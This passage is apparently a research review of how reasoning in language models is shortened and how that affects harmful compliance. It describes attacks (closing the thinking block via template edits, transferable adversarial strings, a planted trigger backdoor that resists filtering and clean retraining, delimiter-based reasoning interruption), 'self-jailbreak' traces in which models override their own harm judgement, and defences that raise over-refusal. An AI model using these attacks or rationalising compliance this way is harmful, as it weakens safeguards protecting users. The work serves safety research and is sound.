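Text can also shorten reasoning without mentioning time or thinking. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five recent models olympiad maths and hard science problems. They presented each problem alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation, or together with a second problem. The models usually reasoned much less when the problem was not presented alone. The largest cut was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on science questions that came after an unrelated problem, and its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. On the same questions after the Shakespeare passage, gpt-oss-120b cut its reasoning by 66%, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

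Rodionov and colleagues located the point in each trace where the model first stated a possible answer, to see which part of the reasoning was lost. The Shakespeare passage shortened Qwen3-32B's reasoning by 12.4% before that point and by 36.1% after it, so most of the loss was in checking. The researchers also removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model regenerate them. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when about 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text preceded the problem. It also wrote words such as "wait" and "but" less often with the irrelevant text.

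If checking a draft against the rules helps a model stay safe, losing this part of the trace could matter more than we would expect from the token count. But Rodionov and colleagues tested no harmful requests, and their result may not apply to every model. A many-shot attack also adds a long block of text, but OpenAI found that most of its attacks left the reasoning of o1-mini and o1-preview about as long as before.

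The finding complicates any test of a think-less prompt. For Qwen3.5-27B, a few hundred tokens of distracting text could cut reasoning by 18%, more than the urgent sentence cut the output of either reasoning model Wang and colleagues tested. A tester would need to compare the prompt with neutral text of the same length to know whether the prompt's wording had any effect.

### Telling the model not to think

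A direct instruction to answer at once has little effect on most open reasoning models. In *BoT*, Zhu and colleagues tested a plain request as a baseline for their own attack. It emptied the thinking trace only in Marco-o1, in 56.2% of cases.

The request still shortened the output of models that kept thinking. Average output fell by 10% to 20% for the DeepSeek-R1 models, by 16% for QwQ, and by 40% for Marco-o1, from 889 tokens to 534. A test that counts only empty traces would record the DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ results as complete failures, even though these cuts were at least as large as most of those from the urgent sentence.

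In *To Think or Not to Think*, a later version of the same work, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tried a stronger instruction that also told the model to begin with an empty thinking block. Two small DeepSeek-R1 models followed the instruction in 2.5% and 3.4% of cases, and their output fell by about 10%. The researchers also showed the models ten worked examples, half of which went straight to the answer, but neither model ever skipped its reasoning.

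*Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that language models keep thinking when told not to. This is probably because reasoning models were trained to open every reply with reasoning, and a single sentence in the prompt may not override such a strong habit. The paper's tests either switch off the provider's thinking feature or demand only the answer, and then examine any text that comes before the answer. They record separately whether the model followed the instruction exactly, whether the extra text was relevant to the question, and whether it contained visible reasoning. Separating these measures is useful because a model can break the instruction by writing a polite opening sentence without reasoning about the problem.

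Wording can still shorten reasoning. OpenAI's think-less prompt cut o1-mini's reasoning, and its designers had looked for a prompt that worked, whereas Zhu and colleagues wanted a simple baseline.

### A thinking block that is already closed

A language model continues the text in front of it and keeps no separate record of whether it has finished thinking. In its training, an answer followed every closing delimiter, so if the text already contains an opening and a closing delimiter with nothing between them, the most likely continuation is an answer.

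We can write this as a formula. Let x be the prompt, t the thinking trace and a the answer. Normally the model first produces a trace and then an answer that depends on it, so the probability of an answer is a sum over all possible traces:

P(a | x) = Σ P(t | x) × P(a | x, t)

An urgent sentence or an instruction to answer at once becomes part of the prompt x. It can make short traces more likely, but the model still generates the trace t and can ignore the request. A closed reasoning block fixes t as the empty trace, ∅, so the probability of the answer a becomes P(a | x, ∅).

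Zhu and colleagues got the idea from jailbreaks that make a model begin its reply with words of agreement, after which it is more likely to comply. To test it, they changed the template that joins a conversation's messages into one string for the model, so that the model's turn started with an empty thinking block.

They tried this on seven open models: four sizes of DeepSeek-R1, two models derived from that family, and QwQ-32B. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the models skipped their thinking in 90% to 100% of cases. Output length and accuracy each fell by about 80% on average and by more than 60% for every model. These are relative falls, so an 80% drop in accuracy would take a model from solving 70% of the problems to solving 14%.

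The loss of accuracy depends on how much reasoning a problem needs. In *BoT*, Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to skip its thinking when it saw a trigger phrase. The phrase reduced its accuracy by a relative 3.2% on basic maths problems and 82.7% on the hardest.

A model that skips its thinking can still do some of the reasoning in its answer, as with the hybrid Qwen3 models. In both versions of the work, the trained DeepSeek-R1-7B skipped its thinking almost every time it saw the trigger, but it solved only 25% of a set of 500 competition problems in the first version and about 67% in the second. The length of the visible answers probably explains the difference. The first model had learned to give bare answers, averaging 18 tokens on a set of test prompts, while the second still wrote almost 400 tokens per problem, enough to work through some of the steps.

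The following table puts these effects side by side:

| What the researchers added | Models | Cut in average tokens | Replies with no thinking | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about a hurry | R1-Llama-70B, QwQ-32B | 1% to 14% | Not reported | Wang and colleagues |
| Irrelevant text or another problem | Five models from 2025 and 2026 | Up to 74% | Not reported | Rodionov and colleagues |
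| Plain instruction not to think | Three DeepSeek-R1 models, QwQ | 10% to 20% | 0% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Plain instruction not to think | Marco-o1 | 40% | 56.2% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Closed thinking block | Seven open models | About 80% | 90% to 100% | Zhu and colleagues |

The studies used different problems, and most of the counts include the answer as well as the trace, so only large gaps are informative. The comparison is slightly fairer across versions of QwQ, whose output fell by 8% to 14% with the urgent sentence, by 16% with the instruction, and by more than 60% with the closed block.

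All of these cuts were measured on tests of knowledge and problem-solving, mainly mathematics. The tests show that models make more mistakes on hard problems without a reasoning trace, but not whether they become more willing to help with something harmful. Recognising a dangerous request might take as little reasoning as a basic sum, in which case models could skip the trace and still do it about as well. Zhu and colleagues even built a monitor that closes the thinking block when the reasoning turns risky.

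### Who could close the block

Anyone who runs an open model can edit its template, as Zhu and colleagues did. An operator might close the reasoning block to save money without realising that this makes answers to hard requests worse.

About a week after releasing R1, DeepSeek changed the template to add the opening thinking delimiter automatically, so that the model has to start thinking. Someone who can write after that delimiter can still make the model skip its thinking. When Zhu and colleagues added only the closing delimiter, the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model skipped its thinking in 98.7% of cases, compared with 99.2% under the old template.

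An ordinary user is in a much weaker position. Their text goes into the user's turn, before the model's turn begins, so any delimiters in it are in the wrong place. Even the stronger instruction in *To Think or Not to Think*, which contained the delimiters, worked in only 2.5% to 3.4% of cases.

A user with technical skill and access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can search automatically for a short string of odd text that makes the model write an empty thinking block itself. When Zhu and colleagues did this with a separate string for each of the 500 competition problems, the attack succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. The attacker doesn't always need the target's own weights, because strings found on two DeepSeek-R1 models worked on other sizes of R1 in 75% to 94% of cases.

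Randomly changing 2% or 5% of the characters in the prompt disrupted these strings and cut the attack's success rate on DeepSeek-R1-7B from 97% to between 4% and 23%, although the smallest R1 model remained more vulnerable. This defence required ten runs of the model for each request, which takes a lot of compute when every run may include a long reasoning trace. According to Zhu and colleagues, the attack doesn't currently work on closed models such as o1, because the attacker has to know the delimiters.

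Someone who can alter the training data can plant the behaviour. In *BoT*, 400 training examples were enough, half of them with a trigger phrase and no reasoning. The models then skipped their thinking 93% to 100% of the time when the phrase appeared, and reasoned normally at least 96% of the time when it didn't. The phrase was an ordinary question that a user could type by accident. A filter that looks for unnatural text caught it only 7% of the time, and further training on 50 clean examples did not remove the behaviour. A retraining defence weakened the template change and the odd strings but barely affected the planted behaviour.

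An attacker might distribute such a model by publishing it as an improved copy of a popular open model, or by using a company's fine-tuning service. Users of that copy would see no obvious warning, because it would reason normally on almost everything they tried.

### When the closing marker never comes

A fault in DeepSeek-R1 at first looked like another case of reasoning cut short. Researchers found that prompts containing long chains of reasoning could make the model stop before giving any answer, which they called the "thinking-stopped" vulnerability. They proposed that the prompt made the model produce the closing delimiter too early, so it skipped its reasoning and wrote its final summary in the space meant for the trace, leaving nothing for the answer.

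Cui and Zuo (2025), in *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested this account and found it wrong. They first got the model to produce the closing delimiter early. The trace ended there, but the reply was not empty, because the model kept reasoning in the space for the answer. They also limited the length of the final answer, which had almost no effect on the number of reasoning tokens. If those tokens had been the summary, the limit should have reduced their number.

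In the third and most direct test, Cui and Zuo took the reasoning from a failed run and asked the model to continue it. The model produced nothing, as if it had already finished. When they added the closing delimiter to the end of the same reasoning, it wrote a normal answer. In the failed run, the model had done its reasoning but never moved on to the answer because the delimiter was missing, not because it came too early.

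This fault removes the answer and leaves the reasoning in place, so the user gets an empty reply instead of a hasty one. It is therefore not a think-less attack, despite its name. But it supports the explanation of why a closed block works, since adding one delimiter was enough to start the answer.

The early-delimiter test also shows a limit to that account. A closing delimiter in the middle of a trace moved the reasoning into the visible reply without stopping it, but an empty block at the start usually prevented most of it. The effect also depended on the deployment. The delimiter that worked on DeepSeek's own service did nothing on copies of R1 run by Tencent and Volcano Engine, which recognised a different one.

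## Open models that became safer when their thinking was removed

In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that six DeepSeek-R1 models gave far fewer harmful responses when they had no thinking trace. Most later comparisons of open models with thinking on and off found a smaller effect in the same direction. OpenAI found that longer reasoning made o1-mini and o1-preview harder to attack, but the experiments on open models show that less thinking doesn't always make a model less safe.

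### From an empty trace to ten thousand tokens

Jiang and colleagues used two sets of harmful requests. StrongReject has 310 plain requests that break usage policies. The 250 prompts from WildJailbreak disguise their requests with tactics that language models extracted from real users' conversations.

The researchers ran each model normally and under three other conditions:

- **No thinking.** The reply began with an empty thinking block, the method that Zhu and colleagues used on maths problems.
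- **Short thinking.** The block contained one ready-made sentence, which remarked that the request needed little thought.
- **Long thinking.** This was a form of budget forcing. Whenever the model tried to close its trace, software removed the closing delimiter and sometimes added a word such as "Wait". This continued until the software had stepped in ten times or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens.

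The table gives the share of responses that Llama-Guard, an automatic safety classifier, judged safe for four of the six models.

| Model | Requests | Normal | No thinking | Short thinking | Long thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | StrongReject | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| R1-1.5B | WildJailbreak | 48.8% | 92.8% | 68.4% | 61.2% |
| R1-7B | StrongReject | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
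| R1-7B | WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| R1-32B | StrongReject | 50.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% |
| R1-32B | WildJailbreak | 57.2% | 98.8% | 92.4% | 58.8% |
| R1-70B | StrongReject | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| R1-70B | WildJailbreak | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

All six models did better under each of the three conditions than they did normally, but the gain from long thinking was sometimes tiny. R1-7B's gain of 2.4 points on WildJailbreak amounts to six prompts, which could easily be chance.

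Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model without a trace can't write unsafe reasoning that leads to an unsafe answer, so it relies on what they call its safety instinct. They think long thinking helps because it lets the model reflect on its earlier reasoning and correct it, but they support this with an example rather than a test. Each "Wait" added to lengthen the thinking was also a cue to re-examine what the model had just written. When the models reasoned normally, their unsafe responses tended to be longer than their safe ones, so extra length alone probably wouldn't have helped.

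Part of the safety gain from removing the trace comes from how the researchers scored responses. They counted the trace as part of the response, so a harmful trace could make a response count as unsafe even if the model then refused. When they scored the two parts separately, 22.4% of the R1 family's responses to StrongReject had an unsafe trace and a safe answer. An empty thinking block removes those cases automatically. But 36.5% of the answers were also unsafe, compared with about 1% of responses without thinking, so most of the improvement comes from safer answers.

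Over-refusal is a bigger worry, because Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the models refused harmless requests under each condition. *ThinkSafe* (2026) tested a method that trains models to refuse harmful requests immediately, without reasoning, and Qwen3-0.6B then refused 83.6% of a set of harmless prompts. The R1 models weren't retrained and only received an empty block, so they may not have behaved this way.

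### The same model with thinking on and off

Empty thinking blocks were probably rare in an R1 model's training. Hybrid models such as Qwen3 learned to answer both with and without thinking, so they allow a fairer comparison. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, gave three of them 2,000 harmful queries from WildJailbreak in each mode.

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on |
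|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

With this many queries, each difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The increases for the 8B and 32B models are clearly real, and the one for the 14B model probably is. But the effect is much smaller than in *SAFECHAIN*. With thinking off, about a third of Qwen3's answers were still harmful, whereas the R1 models with empty traces gave unsafe responses to between 1% and 11% of the WildJailbreak prompts. The R1 models may have been refusing more requests of every kind, or the prompts they were given may have been easier.

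In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang (2026) attacked four Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 8B, with four kinds of jailbreak. On 520 harmful instructions, thinking raised the attack success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and attack. Against the 8B model, an automatically optimised string of odd text succeeded 0.8% of the time with thinking off and 9.2% with it on.

The exception was an attack on the 1.7B model that put an example of a compliant answer in the prompt. Thinking cut its success rate from 75.6% to 55.2%. The attack is similar to the many-shot attack, against which longer reasoning helped OpenAI's models, but it worked slightly better with thinking on against the other three Qwen3 models.

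The pattern also appears in newer models that can read images. In *One Model, Two Modes*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma-4-E4B on harmful requests that combined text and pictures. On the harder of two test sets, the attack success rate was 14.3 to 21.8 percentage points higher with thinking on than off.

This study also measured over-refusal, using harmless requests that look suspicious. For each mode, Wang and colleagues report a balance score, the harmonic mean of the share s of harmful requests that the model handled safely and the share a of harmless ones that it answered:

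balance = 2sa / (s + a)

They don't list s and a separately in their main results, but we can work them out from the other figures. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-4B responded safely to about 45.2% of the harder requests and had a balance score of 61.5, so it must have answered about 96% of the harmless ones. The same calculation for the other cases gives these approximate rates:

| Model | Attack success, thinking off | Attack success, thinking on | Over-refusal, thinking off | Over-refusal, thinking on |
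|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 35% | 55% | 13% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 54% | 16% | 2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 50% | 16% | 6% |

With thinking off, the models refused more harmful requests but also several times as many harmless ones. Over-refusal explains only part of the difference, because the balance score on the harder set is 8 to 13 points better with thinking off. On the easier set, the Qwen models score at most 4 points better with thinking off, and Gemma scores slightly better with thinking on.

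Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, found that thinking can make a model safer or riskier depending on its size. They gave Qwen3 models 1,128 harmful queries and scored how risky each answer was, how easily someone could act on it, and whether the model refused. Thinking made the smallest model (0.6B parameters) and the largest (235B) riskier, but made mid-sized models safer.

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal in the largest model, which has 235B parameters, to an "always-help" tendency, in which a very capable model treats a harmful query as a legitimate exercise. This describes the behaviour more than it explains it, and the evidence for a reversal comes from a single large model. With thinking on, the 235B model failed to explicitly refuse 79.6% of the queries, compared with 46.2% for the 32B model. The 235B model uses only part of its network for each token, but this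 design is probably not the cause, because a 30B model that shares it had the lowest rate in the study, 29.5%.

The result for mid-sized models seems to conflict with Mao and colleagues' finding that thinking made the 8B, 14B and 32B models less safe. The prompts may explain some of the conflict, but not all of it. Thinking could help a model recognise a plain harmful query, but also help it find an innocent reading of a disguised one. Yet removing the trace improved the R1 models' safety more on StrongReject's plain requests than on the disguised ones. The studies also scored answers differently. Mao and colleagues had a classifier label each answer safe or harmful, while Gao and colleagues graded risk on a scale, where a vague harmful answer can score lower than a detailed one.

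### A monitor that stops thinking when it turns risky

Zhu and colleagues turned the closed thinking block into a safety measure. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checks the user's question and then rereads it together with the trace after every 200 tokens. If the question or the reasoning looks risky, the system closes the block, and the reasoning model has to answer at once. The results for DeepSeek-R1-32B were as follows:

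| Requests | Attack success, no monitor | Attack success, monitor | Refusals, no monitor | Refusals, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 34.5% | 0.3% | 73.8% | 96.5% |
| HarmBench | 46.0% | 4.0% | 66.0% | 97.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 41.0% | 3.0% | 36.0% | 92.0% |

The refusal rates are less reliable than the attack success rates. Without the monitor, the two rates for StrongReject add up to more than 100%, so some responses must have counted as both refusals and successful attacks. Zhu and colleagues detected refusals by searching for fixed words and phrases, such as "illegal", so an answer that gave a warning and then complied could count as a refusal.

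We can't attribute these gains to shorter reasoning alone, because the monitor, GPT-4o-mini, also detects danger for the reasoning model and determines when to intervene. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to stop the reasoning after the same number of tokens regardless of its content, and they don't report such a test.

*SAFECHAIN* offers a rough substitute. It closed the thinking block on every prompt without a judge, and only 0.3% of R1-32B's responses to StrongReject and 1.2% of those to WildJailbreak were unsafe. The judge may therefore add little when every prompt is harmful. Its main value would be letting the model reason about everything else. But Zhu and colleagues give no over-refusal rate for the safety monitor, and its list of prohibited topics includes political campaigning and tailored financial advice, so it might well interrupt some harmless requests.

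### Why thinking might make these models less safe

DeepSeek's models learned to reason largely from problems with checkable answers, such as maths and code, so little in that training rewarded recalling a safety rule in the trace, as o1 did at the start of the published trace about multiplication. If that is the problem, training on safe reasoning should help, and it did when Jiang and colleagues trained R1-7B on 40,000 safe responses that included complete thinking traces. The model's share of safe responses rose from 36.4% to 53.4% on StrongReject and from 49.6% to 61.2% on WildJailbreak, with little loss in maths and none in coding.

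But the retrained model was still much less safe than the original model with an empty trace. A lack of safety training can explain why reasoning doesn't help these models refuse, but not why it makes them comply more often.

A second possibility is that the trace lets a model justify complying with a harmful request. Mao and colleagues looked for this by dividing traces into three stages: identifying a risk, analysing it and choosing a response. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they studied, the model had identified the harm and then overridden its own judgement, which they call "self-jailbreak". In more than half of these, it decided adding a warning would be enough. In most of the rest, it assumed the user had a harmless purpose, such as study.

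These traces don't prove that the excuse caused the answer. A model might already be set to comply before it writes the excuse, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that models often encode the decision early in their reasoning. The comparisons with thinking on and off are better evidence of cause, because the answers changed when the researchers changed the thinking.

The long-thinking condition in *SAFECHAIN* is harder to reconcile with this explanation. It gave the models the most room to find excuses, yet they became safer than normal. This is probably because the content of a trace matters more than its length. Mao and colleagues found further support for this when they rewrote the faulty stages of Qwen3-32B's traces and trained the model on the corrected versions. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 35.2% to 3.2%, while the model's average output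 on competition maths hardly changed, from 12,634 tokens to 12,549. Some of the improvement may come from ordinary refusal training, since the new examples also ended in safe answers.

The third explanation is that, without a reasoning trace, a model reverts to refusals it learned before it was trained to reason. This fits R1-70B, which DeepSeek built from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model with safety training. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 350 pairs of responses from the two models. It judged the original model's response safer in 45.7% of pairs and R1-70B's in 32.3%, so the reasoning training seems to have weakened some of the earlier safety training.

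The other five models fit this explanation less well. DeepSeek built them from base models, which learn to continue text and don't go through the same chat training, yet an empty trace raised their safe responses to at least 89% on both sets. If they also default to refusing, they must have learned this elsewhere, perhaps from DeepSeek's own training examples or from refusals in the base models' training text.

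### How the tests differ from OpenAI's

In OpenAI's arithmetic tests, the prompt stated the rule, and the model had to do a calculation to respond correctly. A harmful request usually comes with no rule, and a short refusal is a correct response that may take less work than the harmful answer. Removing the reasoning trace therefore hurts the defender less than it does in the arithmetic tests, and may hinder the attacker more.

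The task can't be the only difference, because OpenAI's human testers also asked for harmful content, and o1-preview still resisted them better when it reasoned for longer. Its training probably matters too.

The studies also differed in the amounts of reasoning they compared. OpenAI compared lower and higher levels, while most of the tests on open models compared normal reasoning with none. When *SAFECHAIN* extended reasoning beyond its normal length, the models became safer, as OpenAI's did with more reasoning. The results conflict most clearly for models that don't think at all, and a prompt that only asks for less thought rarely stops an open model from thinking entirely.

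### What a think-less attack could gain

Each explanation leads to a different prediction. If the reasoning simply lacks safety training, a think-less prompt should have little effect on a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. The prompt could still cause mistakes on tasks where the model reasons well, such as sums with a planted wrong answer.

If models use the trace to justify complying with harmful requests, an attacker would do better to keep the model thinking than to use a think-less prompt. But this depends on which part of the trace is removed. Rodionov and colleagues found that irrelevant text mainly removed the checking that comes after a first answer. An attack that did the same could leave the justification in place and remove the model's chance to reconsider it.

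If a model falls back on its direct answers, its attack success rate should move towards the rate with thinking off, which for Qwen3-32B on WildJailbreak means from 41.5% towards 30.9%. If a prompt emptied the reasoning trace in 60% of runs, the success rate would be 0.6 × 30.9% + 0.4 × 41.5%, or about 35%, roughly six points lower than with thinking on.

None of these studies tested whether a think-less prompt makes a model more likely to give harmful help. Zhu and colleagues tried prompts that cut reasoning short, but only on maths problems. In the safety tests, the researchers or their software controlled the thinking directly rather than through the wording of the request. The short-thinking condition in *SAFECHAIN* is perhaps the closest to what a persuasive prompt might produce, because its trace is a sentence in which the model accepts that little thought is needed. On WildJailbreak,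 R1-7B was less safe with that sentence (64.0%) than with an empty trace (89.2%), but still safer than with normal thinking. The sentence also told the model that it could answer, so its wording may have reduced safety more than its length did.

Removing a model's thinking can make some requests more likely to succeed even when it makes the model safer on average. In the image tests by Wang and colleagues, about 5% of the harder requests got an unsafe answer from Qwen3.5-4B only when thinking was off. An attacker who could use either mode would succeed on about 60% of these requests, compared with 55% with thinking on. The 5% is probably an overestimate of what turning thinking off adds, because each mode had only one try at each request, and a second try with thinking on might have produced unsafe answers to some of the same requests.

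## A 2026 test of whether thinking changes the decision to refuse

Comparing a model with thinking on and off doesn't show when it decides to refuse. The timing matters for think-less attacks because the prompt usually removes only part of the trace. If the model makes that decision in the part that remains, losing the rest should make little difference.

In June 2026, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora reported in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that four open models largely decide at the start of their thinking whether to refuse. A simple test could usually predict the decision from the first token of the trace, and the researchers concluded that thinking after the first fifth rarely changed it.

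The models were Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning (14B parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The 2,500 harmful prompts combined 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak with 500 from FORTRESS, a set of expert-written prompts about threats such as weapons, terrorism and fraud. Another 2,885 harmless prompts came from sets designed to catch over-refusal. Four safety classifiers evaluated each final answer without the reasoning trace, and the answer counted as a refusal if at least three classified it as one.

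This vote measures whether the model refused, not whether its answer was harmful. By this measure, Qwen3-8B complied with 85.7% of the WildJailbreak prompts, but Mao and colleagues judged only 41.4% of its answers to such prompts harmful. Different samples of prompts may explain part of the gap, but many answers that aren't refusals are probably also too vague or cautious to do harm.

### Predicting a refusal from the first token

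As a model processes each token, it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Here, a high total predicts a refusal. Ri and colleagues reduced each state to the 100 directions in which the states varied most. They then fitted the weights on four-fifths of the prompts and tested them on the remaining fifth, changing which fifth they held out until they had tested every prompt.

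They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen compliance. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. An AUROC of 0.9 means the probe scores the refusal higher in 90% of such pairs.

At the first thinking token, the probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Its yes-or-no predictions were right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and compliances weighted equally. A similar probe that saw only the model's first word did little better than chance. The information is therefore in the hidden state, where someone reading the trace could not see it.

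The signal appears just before the trace begins. Probes at 20 positions in the prompt performed poorly until near the end, where their accuracy rose sharply. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, had already found that a linear probe on early parts of the trace could predict the safety of the final answer better than text-based methods could.

Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart the two groups of hidden states were at each position t in the trace:

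J(t) = |μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)|² / V(t)

Here μ_R and μ_C are the average states for refusals and compliances, and V is the total spread within the groups. J was high at the first token, fell through the middle of the trace, and rose again at the end. Five other models showed the same pattern, including Qwen3-32B and two DeepSeek-R1 models. The low values in the middle don't necessarily mean that the decision to refuse or comply was open again, because a mid-trace state also reflects the topic of the current sentence, which could increase the spread and hide the difference between μ_R and μ_C.

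### Cutting the trace and sampling several endings

A probe only predicts. To see what the later thinking does, the researchers cut traces short:

1. They generated eight separate traces for each prompt.
2. They cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, and also kept the whole trace.
3. From each cut, they generated eight final answers and calculated the refusal rate q, the share of the eight that were refusals.
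4. They computed 4q(1 − q) and averaged it over the traces.

The score measures how much the answers from one cut disagree. If half of them are refusals, q = 0.5 and the score is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the maximum. If 95% are refusals, the score is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19, and if they all agree, it is 0. With only eight answers, one that differs from the other seven gives a score of 0.44, and coin flips would average 0.875.

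After 20% of the trace, the average score was below 0.2 for all four models, and it fell further at later cuts. But an average of 0.2 could mean either that almost every trace was nearly settled, or that a fifth of the traces, the ones that would interest an attacker, were evenly split and the rest were unanimous.

A more serious problem is that the score compares answers only within the same cut, not between cuts. If all eight answers comply after 20% of a trace and all eight refuse after the full trace, the score is 0 both times, even though the later thinking reversed the outcome. Low scores alone therefore can't establish that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20%.

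The researchers also tracked attack success and over-refusal at each cut. More thinking tended to make gpt-oss-20b refuse more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, and the other models comply more. So the later trace had some effect, and opposite changes could also cancel out in these totals.

### Turning thinking on, and forcing more of it

For a more direct comparison between no thinking and full thinking, Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers per prompt in each mode. They labelled a prompt as refused if more than half of its answers in that mode were refusals. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same label in both modes, depending on the model and whether the prompts were harmful.

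With thinking on, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning answered more of both, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. The increase in answering agrees with most earlier comparisons of open models, including *SAFECHAIN*.

A majority label can hide large changes in how often a model refuses. If refusals fell from 31 out of 32 to 17, the label would stay the same, but an attacker's chance of success on each attempt would rise from 3% to 47%. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the size of each shift and reached much the same conclusion, with Phi-4-Reasoning as a mild exception. Even the majority label changed on up to 30% of prompts, which is not negligible.

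They also forced the models to think for longer than normal by blocking the token that ends the trace, but this changed little. Forced thinking made the R1 models in *SAFECHAIN* safer, but the "Wait" cues used there may have helped, and blocking the end token doesn't add them.

### Changes of mind in the text

Traces often look like deliberation. A model may raise a safety concern, conclude that the user probably means well, and then return to the concern. To find out whether such turns matter, Ri and colleagues generated four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three commercial models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Only 15% to 34% of traces switched from one leaning to the other.

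For each change, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after it and generated 100 answers from each point. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed on whether to refuse. A model could therefore write that it had doubts about a request when it was almost certain to comply.

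A finding of "no significant effect" does not rule out a modest one. When refusal rates are near 50%, the rates in two samples of 100 answers each have to differ by about 14 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The labels were also uncertain, since all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences.

Between 87% and 98% of the changes that had a significant effect moved the answer in the direction of the text. Such changes were uncommon, at about one for every five traces in Olmo-3-7B-Think and one for every eleven in gpt-oss-20b. But they show that reasoning can sometimes change these models' decisions, and a think-less prompt could prevent that.

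### What existing defences changed

Many defences try to make a model safer by having it think about safety. Ri and colleagues tested nine of them. Three add text while the model runs, and six retrain it. The table shows one of each kind. SafePath, in the version used here, starts the trace with a short reminder about safety, and STAR-1 trains the model on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies.

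| Model | Attack success, no defence | SafePath | STAR-1 | Over-refusal, no defence | SafePath | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 68.2% | 41.0% | 6.0% | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 30.7% | 39.2% | 21.2% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 31.9% | 35.8% | 38.5% | 71.9% | 45.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 22.5% | 71.7% | 44.9% | 48.8% | 14.8% |

Across the 36 combinations of model and defence, over-refusal rose whenever attack success fell. ThinkSafe, for example, cut Qwen3-8B's attack success rate to 30.9% but raised its over-refusal rate to 44.6%. STAR-1 instead made gpt-oss-20b far more compliant, perhaps because the new examples displaced OpenAI's safety training. The researchers kept each method's recipe fixed across models, so some failures may come from a poor fit between recipe and model.

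Requiring both rates to fall is also a strict standard. By the balance score used earlier for the image models, Qwen3-8B improves from 23 to 47 with SafePath and to 57 with STAR-1, while Phi-4-Reasoning falls from 57 to 40 with SafePath. The harmless prompts were unusually difficult. Without any defence, gpt-oss-20b refused 58.1% of the prompts in one over-refusal set but 3.0% in another, so its 44.9% average is weak evidence of how often it refuses everyday requests.

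The defences didn't make the models deliberate more. In almost every comparison, the three run-time methods reduced changes of mind in the trace, including those that affected the answer. A reminder at the start seems to push the model towards refusal straight away, which leaves less to reconsider. Retraining methods that used the model's own traces also reduced these changes. Methods that used traces from elsewhere, such as STAR-1, made the outcome harder to predict from the first token and left about as many changes that affected the answer.

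### What this would mean for a think-less attack

If these results hold, cutting the later part of the trace should change few refusals. The success rates on short and normal traces, s and n in the formula for separating length from wording, would be almost equal, so shortening the trace would barely help the attacker. An urgent sentence that shortens a trace by a tenth would leave in place the part that affects the decision to refuse.

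An attacker's sentence about hurrying might still change the decision before thinking starts. The signal that predicts refusal forms near the end of the prompt, after the model has processed the request and anything added to it. The truncation test can't detect this effect because it changes only the trace, not the prompt.

Gpt-oss-20b is a partial exception because it refused more when it thought. A prompt that emptied its reasoning trace might therefore raise attack success, though it would probably lower over-refusal too.

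### A forecast is not a decision

The probe result does not prove that the model decides before it thinks. A model could decide during the trace and reach the same decision every time for a given type of request. A probe that detected the type would then predict the outcome well, even if the reasoning was necessary. Some of the probe's success may also come from detecting which set a prompt belongs to, because refusal rates differ so much between sets.

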